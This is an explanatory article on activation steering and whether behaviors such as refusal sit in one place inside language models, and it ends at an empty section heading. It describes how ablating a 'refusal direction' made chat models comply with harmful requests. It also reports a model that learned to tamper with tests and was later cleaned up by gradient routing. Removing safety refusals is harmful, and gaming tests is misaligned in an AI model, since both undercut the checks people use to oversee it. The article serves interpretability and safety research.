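# What steering directions show about whether behaviors are localized in language models

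## What do steering and localization mean?

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Activation steering changes a model's behavior without retraining it or rewording the prompt. Researchers alter some of the numbers the model computes as it runs, which can make its answers more flattering or less truthful, or make it decline a request it would otherwise have fulfilled. Often, they simply add or remove one fixed list of numbers at some point in the computation.

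If one small change controls a whole behavior, the behavior may sit in one place in the network, and someone who found that place could remove it. Whether this follows depends on what "one place" means and on what exactly steering changes.

### Activations and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. For each token in the text, each layer computes a list of numbers called the token's activation at that layer. The list has 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, an early model (*The Communication Map of a Transformer*, 2026). Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each token's activation separately.

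A layer does not replace the activation it receives. It computes something from that activation and adds the result, which is the reason *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives for the name "residual stream". The residual stream is the running sum that every layer reads from and writes to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal computations of neural networks, write the sum after layer $\ell$ roughly as follows, leaving out some rescaling steps:

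$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the list of numbers that represents the token when it enters the network, and the other terms are the outputs of each layer's components. The model computes its prediction of the next token from the final sum.

Each layer only adds to the stream, so what an early layer writes stays available to all later layers unless a later component cancels it. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* (2025) relies on this when it looks across the whole stream for a pattern found at one layer. Steering changes the sum of what the components have written, and that sum doesn't show how much each component contributed. If the stream has a value of 3 on some measure, one attention head may have written all of it, or forty components may have written a little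 each.

### Why researchers expect concepts to be directions

An activation with 768 entries is a point in a 768-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a unit vector, a vector of length one. An activation's component along a direction is a single number that measures how far the activation extends in that direction.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the interest in directions to language models from 2013, in which the step from "queen" to "king" roughly matched the step from "woman" to "man", so a single direction seemed to represent gender. The pattern was less consistent than this famous example suggests. A later set of word representations solved 75% of such analogies on one test but under 30% on a larger one.

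The general form of this idea is now called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) writes the activation as a sum of vectors, $h = \sum_i c_i$, one for each concept the network is representing at that moment. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a model as adjusting sliders along many directions at once.

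Researchers look for concepts in whole directions, rather than in single entries of the list, partly because no operation in the residual stream singles out individual entries, so a concept has no particular reason to line up with one. Another reason is that single neurons, where researchers first looked, often respond to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by packing them into directions that are only nearly perpendicular. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, since neurons can respond to unrelated concepts for other reasons.

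The evidence for directions is good in some cases and poor in others. In one experiment, researchers studied a small model trained on move records of the board game Othello. They tried to recover the board from the model's activations using linear probes, which are classifiers that work from weighted sums of an activation's entries. Probes for black versus white discs reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%. The model did encode the board linearly, but using a slightly different concept from the one the researchers first tried.

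Other concepts do not fit on a line. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The strong version of the hypothesis, that networks represent every feature as a direction, therefore looks false. The weak version, that they represent some features this way, is hard to disprove. Lee and colleagues object that it is too vague to test, and ask that any claim specify the model, layer, feature and data.

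People confuse whether a linear formula can read a concept from an activation with whether the rest of the network uses that concept to produce the output. A probe gives evidence about the first, and steering gives evidence about the second. Neither shows how many components computed the concept.

### How to find, add and remove a direction

The usual recipe starts from two contrasting sets of inputs, for instance questions followed by flattering answers and the same questions followed by candid ones. Researchers run the model on both sets, record the activations at one layer and average each set. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector $r$, and dividing $r$ by its length gives the difference-in-means direction $\hat r$:

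$$r = \mu_A - \mu_B, \qquad \hat r = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

The component of an activation $x$ along this direction is the dot product $\hat r \cdot x$, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Activation addition moves the activation along the direction by an amount the researcher sets with the number $\alpha$. Directional ablation removes the activation's entire component along the direction.

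$$\text{addition: } x' = x + \alpha r \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

Suppose that, in two dimensions, activations average $(4, 3)$ for flattering answers and $(1, -1)$ for candid ones. The difference is $(3, 4)$, its length is 5, and the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. An activation at $(5, 0)$ has a component of $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 0 = 3$ along the direction. Ablation subtracts 3 times the direction, which is $(1.8, 2.4)$, and leaves $(3.2, -2.4)$. The component is now $0.6 \times 3.2 - 0.8 \times 2.4 = 0$. Addition with $\alpha = 1$ would have moved the original activation to $(8, 4)$ and raised its component from 3 to 8.

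Ablating $r$ from the two averages moves both to the same point, $(1.12, -0.84)$, because they differ only along $r$. After ablation, two individual activations can still differ in every remaining dimension, of which there is one in the toy example and 767 in GPT-2 small. If the model can use one of those differences to distinguish flattery from candor, ablation at this layer leaves that difference intact.

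There is a sense in which the mean difference is the best possible choice. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, consider pairs of activations, one with the desired behavior and one without, and look for the single shift $v$ that brings the second closest to the first on average. If $d$ is the difference within a pair and $\bar d$ its average, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert d - v\rVert^2 = \mathbb{E}\lVert d - \bar d\rVert^2 + \lVert \bar d - v\rVert^2$$

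The choice of $v$ affects only the last term, and that term vanishes when $v = \bar d$. In multiple-choice tests on a small Llama chat model, the method beat three other ways of choosing the vector on all seven behaviors tested. On corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, it reached 90% accuracy, compared with 82% for the runner-up.

But the theorem holds for any collection of pairs whose averages are finite, even if the rest of the network ignores the activations. So it justifies the mean difference as a summary of the examples, without supporting any conclusion about mechanism. Im and Li add that the best shift on average may not suit every example.

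The direction that best separates two sets of activations can differ from the one that changes behavior most. *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.1-70B, the mean-difference vector suppressed calls to external tools far more strongly than the direction that best separated the activations. The proposed explanation, still a hypothesis, is that the response format confines the decision to call a tool to a single token. Steering at that token may be enough to control the behavior, even if the underlying concept has no consistent direction in the residual stream.

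Averages are not the only source of directions. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations out of a large dictionary of vectors:

$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_m d_m$$

The dictionary has more entries than the activation has dimensions, and training penalizes the coefficients $z$ so that only a few are active at once. Each entry, together with its coefficient, is called a latent. Researchers label a latent by looking at the texts that activate it most, and many latents are easier to interpret than single neurons. However, the latents depend on how the autoencoder is trained, and training can produce duplicates or let a specific latent absorb part of a general one.

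A steering vector can be analyzed as a sum of latents. In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026), 48 of 16,384 latents account for half the squared length of a vector for autonomy, and 315 account for 95%. The vector is still one direction, because any sum of vectors is a single vector. The experiments also included vectors for four other traits. All five vectors were almost perpendicular to one another, yet their effects on behavior overlapped, so counting directions is not the same as counting mechanisms.

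### Three senses of "localized"

People who say that a behavior is localized in a direction may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

The weakest claim, single-direction control, is that changing one direction turns the behavior up or down. It describes the effect of an intervention. A stronger claim, compact implementation, is that a small set of components or weights computes the behavior. The strongest, separable removal, is that the behavior can be deleted everywhere without damaging anything else.

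A central heating system shows how the weakest claim can be true without the others. A single thermostat dial controls the temperature of the house well. But the heat is produced and delivered by a boiler, a pump, pipework and a radiator in every room, so the implementation is spread throughout the house. Taking the thermostat off the wall doesn't remove the heating either, because someone can join the two loose wires and the boiler will fire. Taking out the boiler would be more thorough, but in many houses that also removes the hot water, and there may still be an electric heater in the spare room.

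The comparison with a dial makes steering seem better understood than it is. An engineer installed the dial to control that system, so people know what it connects to. Researchers compute a steering direction from examples and then have to find out whether the network ordinarily uses it as a control.

### From control to removal

Set out in steps, the inference from steering to localization runs like this:

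1. Adding a certain direction to the activations makes the model show the behavior where it otherwise would not.
2. Ablating the same direction stops the behavior where the model would otherwise show it.
3. A direction with both effects marks the one place where a small set of components or weights computes the behavior, and the network uses that place for nothing else.
4. Therefore the behavior has a compact implementation, and deleting it there removes it everywhere at no other cost.

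The first two premises are experimental results, and for some behaviors they are well supported. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) reports both for refusal in 13 open chat models. Together they amount to single-direction control. The conclusion also depends on the third premise, which usually goes unstated. The formulas for addition and ablation don't support that premise, because they operate on a running sum that any number of components may have contributed to and any number may read from. Barez and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the gap, since a direction that steers refusal need not be the model's only or complete representation of it. The conclusion may still be true for a particular behavior, but it needs its own evidence.

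Localization matters in practice because a developer may want to remove a disposition from a model, meaning something it tends to do, such as flattering its users, without losing its abilities. Attempts to delete things from trained models have often failed. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, review methods for making a model unlearn knowledge or abilities and find that a tiny amount of further training often brings them back. Models also quickly relearned a concept after researchers cut out the parts tied to it. Cloud and colleagues suggest that this may be because it is very hard to identify the right part of a network after training.

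Gradient routing sets the location of a behavior in advance by restricting which parts of a network learn from which data. In one demonstration, researchers trained a model so that, across a band of layers, learning to predict the word "California" could affect only one entry of the residual stream. After training, that entry was also associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, none of which the researchers had routed there. Adding a single number to the entry made the model write about California.

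Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, applied the method to cheating. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that it could pass by tampering with the test. Whenever a monitor caught one kind of tampering, they updated only a designated set of extra neurons on that attempt. The finished model used that trick on up to 38% of attempts. Deleting the extra neurons reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero, and on a version of the puzzles where cheating was impossible, the model still solved about 16 percentage points more than it had before this training. In a comparison run, the researchers trained the same extra neurons on every attempt and deleted them at the end, and the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

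Deleting a behavior can work cleanly when training has put it in a known place, but ordinary training doesn't set aside such a place. Someone who wants to remove a disposition from an ordinary model has to find where it is, if it is in any particular place, and a steering direction is often the first clue.

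## What did the single-direction experiments on refusal find?

The best-known evidence that one direction can control a whole behavior comes from experiments on refusal. Developers train chat models to refuse requests that could help someone do harm. In June 2024, Arditi and colleagues reported that they could turn this behavior off or on in 13 models by changing a single direction in each.

The project began as a search for the parts of the network that produce refusal. In *Refusal mechanisms*, a December 2023 write-up, Arditi and Obeso looked for the attention heads responsible in a small Llama-2 chat model. The larger team continued the search and found the rough outlines of a circuit, a set of parts that together carry out a computation. But they learned little from it, according to *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, their April 2024 preview of the paper.

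So the researchers turned from studying the network's parts to studying what its activations represent. They hypothesized that many kinds of harmful requests all produce the same intermediate feature, and that the model refuses once this feature is in the residual stream. If so, erasing the feature should stop refusal, and inserting it should make the model refuse harmless requests.

### Choosing one direction for each model

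The 13 models came from five families (Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3) and ranged from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers computed a difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless instructions at many points in the network. A model with 32 layers has 32 candidate directions for each token position they examined.

They then tested the candidates on further instructions and kept the one whose ablation reduced refusal the most. To qualify, a direction also had to cause refusal when they added it, and ablating it had to leave the model's responses to harmless instructions nearly unchanged.

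The final tests used instructions that had played no part in choosing the direction, so the results are unlikely to come from a lucky pick. The experiments show that each model has at least one direction with both effects, but there may be others, because the search only looked for the best candidate. The chosen layer is the one whose direction did best in these trials, and the model may compute its decision to refuse somewhere else.

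The two tests also agree partly because the researchers had already discarded candidate directions that failed to cause refusal. The preview is more informative because the researchers chose directions there only by the effect of ablating them, and the same directions still caused refusal when added.

### What happened when they removed or added it

For the removal test, Arditi and colleagues gave each model 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench, a public collection covering ten categories such as fraud and disinformation. The unmodified models refused nearly all of them, but largely stopped refusing when the researchers ablated the direction at every layer and token. For the addition test, the researchers gave the models 100 harmless instructions and added the difference-in-means vector at one layer, and the models began to refuse those too.

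Some of the induced refusals included reasons. In the preview, Gemma 7B refused to list five books on machine learning on the grounds that doing so would be unethical. Asked why gamification matters in education, it described gamification as harmful and potentially addictive. The model still identified the topic of each request, but treated it as dangerous.

The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The refusal score is 1 if an answer contains any phrase from a list of common refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and 0 otherwise. The safety score is 1 if a second language model, trained to recognize harmful content, classifies the answer as safe. They averaged each score over all the answers.

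Matching phrases is cheap and easy to reproduce, but it says little about an answer that contains none of the phrases. The model may have complied, declined in unusual words or produced gibberish. Arditi gave the example of a damaged model that repeats the word "turtle" forever, which would count as not refusing. The safety score helps to tell these cases apart, assuming that the second model judges correctly:

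| Answer to a harmful request | Refusal score | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Declines with a listed phrase | 1 | 1 |
| Declines in words that are not on the list | 0 | 1 |
| Repeats a meaningless word | 0 | 1 |
| Gives the harmful content | 0 | 0 |
| Apologizes with a listed phrase, then gives the harmful content | 1 | 0 |

For Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score (the share of answers containing a listed refusal phrase) from 0.95 to 0.01, and the safety score (the share counted as safe) from 0.97 to 0.15. At least 14% of the answers after ablation were therefore safe but contained no listed phrase. Some of these may be refusals in other words, and others may be confused or evasive. The two scores can't distinguish between these cases, so they don't quite show that refusal almost vanished. Still, most of the answers contained harmful content, which a model that had merely broken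 down would be unlikely to produce.

### One layer in one test, every layer in the other

The researchers added the direction at one layer but ablated it at every layer, by removing its contribution each time a part of the network wrote to the residual stream.

Ablation is applied after every write because later layers can write the direction back into the stream. Suppose that, on a harmful request, the activation has a component of 4 along the direction after layer 12, and ablation there brings it to 0. If layer 13 then detects from other information that the request is harmful and writes 2.5 along the same direction, the component rises to 2.5 and the model may still refuse. Ablating after every write keeps it at 0. Addition doesn't have this problem because what one layer adds normally stays in the stream.

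This design cleanly tests whether the model can refuse without the direction, but it can't show which layers matter. In an online discussion of the preview, Arditi said that ablating everywhere was unnecessary, and that the team had results in which only a narrow range of layers mattered. They ablated at all layers because that was simpler to describe. If only a narrow range matters, that is some evidence about where in the network the direction has its effect, but it doesn't show how many attention heads and MLPs write to the direction by that point.

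The addition test changed only one layer, but the researchers added the vector at every token, including each new token the model wrote. Arditi called this fairly strong and believed a weaker version would also have worked. The vector was sized so that adding it once moves the average harmless activation exactly onto the average harmful one.

Ablation also has a natural scale. According to Arditi, the component along the direction is close to zero for most harmless requests and strongly positive for harmful ones, so setting it to zero gives a harmful request roughly the value that a harmless one would have. He suggested, as a rough mental model, that refusal is either on or off, whereas something like sentiment varies continuously from very negative to very positive.

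The team considered it new that removing one direction could consistently stop refusal while the model went on writing coherent text. In the preview they called the addition result unsurprising, and pointed out that in 2023 researchers had already raised refusal of harmless requests by 8 percentage points by adding a direction for harmfulness.

### What the researchers claimed

Arditi and colleagues describe the direction as "necessary and sufficient" for refusal, and say that a one-dimensional subspace (all the multiples of one direction) mediates refusal. In causal analysis, a mediator is something that a cause acts through. Their claim is roughly that a harmful request produces a large component along the direction, and that this component leads the model to refuse. Fixing the component at zero prevents the model from refusing harmful requests, and raising it makes the model refuse harmless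 ones.

"Necessary" and "sufficient" are strong words for what the tests covered. The direction was close to necessary for refusal in the tested models on the 100 harmful instructions. It was sufficient in that adding it at the chosen layer caused refusal on typical harmless instructions. Even given both results, the models could still refuse in some other way under different circumstances.

In the paper's experiments on the Llama-2 family, the effect of removing the direction varied with whether the model received a system prompt, which is text that a developer places before a conversation to tell the model how to behave. The default Llama-2 prompt explicitly asks for safe answers, so one possible explanation is that the model can refuse by following that instruction, even after researchers remove the direction. If that is right, the direction is necessary for the refusals that a model produces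 without such an instruction, but not for all refusals.

In the preview, the researchers say that they do not fully understand how a model computes the direction from a harmful request, or how it turns the direction into the text of a refusal. They therefore claim less about mechanism than their choice of words might suggest. Someone would need to know both things to say where refusal is implemented.

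Arditi and colleagues also make no claim about what the direction represents. They call it the "refusal direction" for convenience, but it may stand for harm, danger or something that people have no word for. The method can't settle this, because the two sets of instructions differ both in whether they are harmful and in whether the model refuses them. Harm is a plausible reading because the direction also appears in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants. Arditi's preliminary view was that a base model learns some feature for harmfulness from ordinary text, and that safety training then connects refusal to it.

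The result also may not hold for untested models, including larger and proprietary ones. The procedure for finding the direction relied on rules of thumb, and the researchers call their work an "existence proof" of such directions. They also consider every available measure of a model's coherence flawed. Ablating the direction changed most general abilities little, but it lowered scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

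### How "mediated by" came to mean "implemented in"

Later writers often state the result in stronger terms. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) describes refusal in a transformer as "governed by a single linear direction" and treats where it is located in the model as the next question. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in evaluating AI safety, places the finding under a heading about modular refusal circuits. It treats "layer-localized refusal directions" as causal evidence for a modular mechanism, though only within the model families tested.

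A direction is not a part of the network in the way that an attention head is, and Arditi and colleagues identify several heads that write to the refusal direction. But if a behavior depends on one direction, and researchers find that direction at a particular layer, the layer looks like the place where the behavior is. The phrase "refusal direction" encourages this reading because it sounds like the name of a part.

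The earlier experiments in *Refusal mechanisms* show how different the answers to the two questions can be. Arditi and Obeso ran the small Llama-2 model on harmful requests, recorded the outputs of its attention heads, and copied the outputs of six heads at a single token into its run on a harmless request. When asked how to make a pie, the model agreed to help but warned against using illegal ingredients. When they doubled the six outputs, it refused on the grounds that pies can cause harm.

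In the reverse experiment, they removed the contributions of the same six heads while the model was reading a harmful request, or replaced them with the heads' outputs from a harmless one. The model still refused strongly. Arditi concluded that the heads were sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it, and that other pathways must be able to trigger it. Yet the researchers could suppress refusal by averaging the signal from those heads into one direction and subtracting it from the residual stream.

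This was a preliminary study of one model, with 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests that all followed the same template. Still, the researchers could suppress refusal through a direction but not by disabling the parts that seemed to produce that direction, presumably because other parts also write to it. Under the three senses of "localized", this is evidence for single-direction control and against the most obvious candidate for a compact implementation.

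*Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) later looked for the location of refusal more directly, by transplanting groups of weights between models. Refusal carried over mainly with the MLPs, especially those in layers 8 to 11. The paper describes this as evidence about where the model stores safety-relevant information and says it doesn't show how the model computes a refusal. A steering direction is weaker evidence about storage, because researchers can find and change it without knowing which weights produced it.

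The single-direction result dates from 2024, and the 13 models it tested are now several generations old. Later work has confirmed parts of it and qualified others. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), adding a refusal direction generally made models refuse more, but the size of the effect varied substantially by model family. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) cites several studies that found additional directions, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports distinct directions for different kinds of refusal.

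## What do adding and removing a direction each prove?

Arditi and colleagues claim that a direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, based on two experiments. Adding the direction tests whether it is sufficient, and ablating it tests whether it is necessary. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) interpret the two experiments the same way in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They add that many steering studies mainly test addition, and that successful addition doesn't by itself establish that a single direction controls the behavior.

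Sufficiency and necessity don't imply each other. A dropped match is enough to start a forest fire, but it isn't necessary, because lightning can start one too. Oxygen is necessary for the fire but doesn't start it.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) makes the same point about patching, in which researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another. To study how a model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome", they might copy activations between that prompt and "The Louvre is in". Copying activations from a run that shows a behavior into a run that lacks it tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behavior. Copying the other way tests whether the activations being replaced were necessary to maintain it. The same logic applies to steering, but steering changes only one component of the activation.

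### What each test leaves open

A successful addition doesn't show where the model normally computes what the researcher added. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". If researchers copy the neuron's output into a run on random words, the model writes "Prize" whatever the head does in that run, because the neuron's output was already computed from both words. Copying only the head's output doesn't produce "Prize", because "Peace" is still missing. The sufficiency test therefore identifies only the neuron, although the model needs both components.

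Adding a direction at layer 15, for example, also supplies a finished result, so the experiment bypasses whatever the first 14 layers usually do to produce it.

A successful ablation shows that something later in the network depends on the removed component, but not which parts of the network produced it. Arditi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction at every layer, which removes every part's contribution to it at once. Because a damaged model may also stop refusing, Wang and colleagues count an intervention as successful only if the behavior changes and the answer remains coherent.

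As Heimersheim and Nanda note, patching experiments also support no conclusion about prompts outside the tested set, and the same is true of steering.

### One direction, ten detectors

A hypothetical ten-layer network shows how a direction can pass both tests even when the behavior is implemented across many layers. Each layer has one detector for a different sign of harm. On a harmful request, every detector adds 0.1 along the same direction, so the component along that direction reaches 1.0 after layer 10. On a harmless request, it stays at 0. After layer 10, the network refuses if the component exceeds 0.5.

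| Intervention in the invented network | Final component | Does it refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| None, harmful request | 1.0 | Yes |
| Ablate the direction at every layer, harmful request | 0 | No |
| Add 1.0 along the direction, harmless request | 1.0 | Yes |
| Delete any one detector, harmful request | 0.9 | Yes |
| Delete any four detectors, harmful request | 0.6 | Yes |
| Delete any five detectors, harmful request | 0.5 | No |

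The direction is necessary and sufficient for refusal, so this network has single-direction control. But ten separate detectors contribute to that direction, and deleting any one of them doesn't change the network's behavior. Changing it requires deleting five, and any of the 252 possible sets of five would work, so no particular set is the location of refusal.

Ablating the direction at a single layer would also be misleading. If a researcher ablates it only after layer 4, the six remaining detectors write 0.6 and the network refuses. If the researcher instead ablates it only after layer 5, the remaining detectors write just 0.5 and the network complies. Layer 5 looks special only because of where the threshold is.

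The detectors can still be found, but this takes a different experiment from steering. A researcher who measured the component, rather than whether the network refuses, would see it drop by 0.1 each time a detector was deleted. Mueller (2024) observes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that causes in neural networks usually add up in this way, so each has a measurable effect.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar mismatch in real models. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to follow a series of moves and write down the current state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves. They flipped this bit in the model's activations without changing the written text, then checked whether the model applied the next move to the altered state. It did so 80% of the time in one version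 of the task, Q8, and 91% in another, D8. With comparable edits in random directions, it did so only about 2% of the time.

The effect needed one direction in Q8 and two in D8, out of 3,584 dimensions, but the model used the altered bit through very different routes. In Q8, blocking a single attention connection in layer 22 removed 94% of the effect. In D8, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and blocking four connections together removed 68.7%. These connections read the bit rather than write it, so they aren't an exact counterpart of the ten detectors. But they show that the number of directions needed for control doesn't reliably indicate how many parts are involved.

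*Steering Awareness* (2025) describes an even more spread-out behavior in a version of Gemma 2 9B trained to report when someone has steered it. Adding one calculated change to the model's activations near the end of the network was enough to trigger a report. Removing attention heads hardly changed the detection rate, and the researchers found no small group of heads that was necessary for detection.

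### Two channels

A second invented network has two channels, each with its own direction. Channel A carries signs that a request could lead to injury, and channel B carries signs that it is illegal. The network refuses if the component along either direction exceeds 0.5.

Suppose a request is both dangerous and illegal, and its components along directions A and B are both 1.0. If we ablate only one direction, the other stays at 1.0 and the network still refuses, so neither direction is necessary for refusal. The network stops refusing only when we ablate both. On a harmless request, adding either direction causes refusal, so each direction is sufficient.

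Suppose a researcher tests only requests that are dangerous but legal. Channel B stays at 0, so ablating A stops every refusal. Direction A now passes both tests, and the researcher might reasonably call it necessary and sufficient for refusal. Testing an illegal but physically harmless request would disprove this. A finding of necessity therefore depends heavily on how varied the test inputs are.

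Philosophers use the term "overdetermination" for the case where both channels are active. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) gives the standard usage, in which the term refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to. Mueller's example is two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken it, so the bottle still breaks if one is taken away, and removing one cause at a time identifies neither. In a related case, which does occur in language models, a backup acts only when the usual cause is missing.

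Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for it in GPT-2 small in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*. They used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". They sorted connections between components into three kinds of logic gate. An OR gate works if any of its inputs is present, an AND gate needs all of them, and an ADDER gate sums them. Removing one input of an OR gate barely changed the model's output.

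That result follows partly from the method, because Chen and colleagues classified connections as belonging to OR gates when restoration tests detected them but removal tests did not. A more informative finding is that the inputs to an OR gate came almost exclusively from components that do the same job, as one would expect of backups. However, GPT-2 small is very small by current standards, and completing a sentence with a name is much simpler than deciding whether to refuse.

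Mueller recommends running both kinds of test and keeping any component that passes either. This finds more of the relevant components than ablation alone, but it can still miss combinations because testing every possible set is impractical.

### Changing a fact where it isn't stored

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) had already directly tested the link between location and control for factual knowledge. It checked whether the best place to change a fact, such as the Space Needle being in Seattle, is in the layers thought to store it.

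They located facts by causal tracing, which is a kind of patching. Researchers first add random noise to the representation of the subject, "Space Needle", so that the model no longer gives the right answer. They then copy in undamaged activations from a few neighboring layers and measure how much of the right answer's probability returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{noised}}}{p_{\text{original}} - p_{\text{noised}}}$$

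For the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 without noise and 0.001 with it. Activations that brought the probability back to 0.462 would have a tracing effect of 0.5. A large effect suggests that the layers those activations come from carry the fact.

Hase and colleagues changed facts using ROME, a method that rewrites weights in one MLP layer so that the model gives a chosen false answer. They tested 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, originally answered correctly, and edited each fact separately at nine layers. They scored an edit by how far it raised the probability of the false answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

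The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME's developers had recommended editing on the basis of average tracing results, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and the tracing effect alone accounted for 1.6%. Using both accounted for 94.8%, so tracing added almost no predictive information beyond the layer.

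These figures look a little more dramatic than they are, because ROME scored above 96% on average at every tested layer except the last, which left tracing little variation to predict. But the high scores also show that edits worked well in layers where tracing found little sign of the fact. The researchers then tried three more editing methods and four more goals, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. The choice of layer explained less there, 58.5% on average over all the combinations, which left more variation for tracing to explain, but tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Erasure is the closest of these goals to removing a behavior, and knowing where the fact was didn't help with that either.

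Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Information builds up over the layers, so a strong enough change at one layer may override what other layers have added. They leave this as a hypothesis, and a slightly puzzling one, since reordering a transformer's layers usually ruins the model, which suggests that it matters where information enters. They still think tracing measures where the model carries a fact during a run, but that this differs from where someone can best intervene to change the fact.

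Their experiments covered short factual prompts and two fairly small models, and later results are mixed. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) compares the two measures across layers in models that generate text by filling in masked words. The correlation between them was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in another. Tracing can also give different answers for the same fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), it placed the Eiffel Tower's location at layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on the wording of the prompt. Some researchers still use tracing to choose where to edit, as in *Moir* (2026).

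Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found the same problem with edits to activations, which are closer to steering. Earlier researchers had made a model more truthful by shifting the outputs of 16 of its 1,024 attention heads, which they chose because probes could read truthfulness from them. When Wang and Veitch repeated this, the chosen heads at first looked special, because the same kind of edit at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. But when they used training to find the best possible edit for each set of heads, random heads worked about as well as the chosen ones. Of 24 random heads edited one at a time, five were each as effective as fine-tuning the whole model, and probes couldn't read truthfulness well from any of the five.

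The chosen heads stood out because the original edits suited them, not because truthfulness was located there. This is strong evidence against inferring a location from a successful edit, at least when the edit was found by a search. This evidence applies less directly to the refusal direction, because researchers computed it as a difference of averages and selected it from a limited set of candidates. An optimized edit may also work by creating an effect that the model doesn't normally produce.

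### What a bottleneck is good for

Finding a direction that is both necessary and sufficient is still informative. In the ten-detector network, information about harm can reach the decision only through that direction. Mueller calls such a point a causal bottleneck and sees no reason to expect one at the level of single neurons or attention heads. The whole residual stream is trivially a bottleneck after each layer, because everything passes through it. Finding that one direction among thousands is a bottleneck would tell us much more about how the network is organized.

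A direction that is both necessary and sufficient for a behavior may be enough for monitoring. A monitor could read the component along the direction and raise an alarm when it is high. Because the direction is necessary, the model never shows the behavior without setting off the alarm, and because it is sufficient, the alarm doesn't go off without the behavior. This holds however many detectors write to the direction. Wang and Veitch say that monitoring requires a location to be unique or at least necessary. In the two-channel network, for example, a monitor on channel A would miss every request that triggers only B. The monitor is also only as reliable as the tests of necessity, which cover a limited set of inputs.

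Controlling a model while it runs requires only a direction that is sufficient to turn the behavior on, even if other directions can do the same. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that many different vectors had indistinguishable effects on behavior in two models, so the effects couldn't show which vector, if any, represents the concept. The vectors still steered the models reliably, and the paper calls the limitation "representational, not functional".

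Removal is harder because ablating the direction in the ten-detector network leaves all ten detectors working, and further training might connect them to refusal by another route. Even when a behavior passes through a bottleneck, removal may harm other behaviors that depend on the same direction. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) tests this for knowledge by applying the same three unlearning methods to models that differ in how much their internal representations overlap. In models with less overlap, unlearning consistently removed the target material with less damage to everything else. How much removal damages other behaviors therefore depends partly on what else shares the representation, which neither adding nor ablating the target behavior measures.

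Even knowing where a behavior is located may help only sometimes when changing it. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), researchers trained models from five families on human corrections of their mistakes, either without restricting the layers or only in the layers that experiments had marked as causal. In a Qwen model, the restricted version corrected the mistakes almost as well with 3.3 million trainable parameters instead of 15 million, and it did less damage to behavior that had been fine before. Results across the five families were mixed.

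## Can an intervention create an effect the model does not normally produce?

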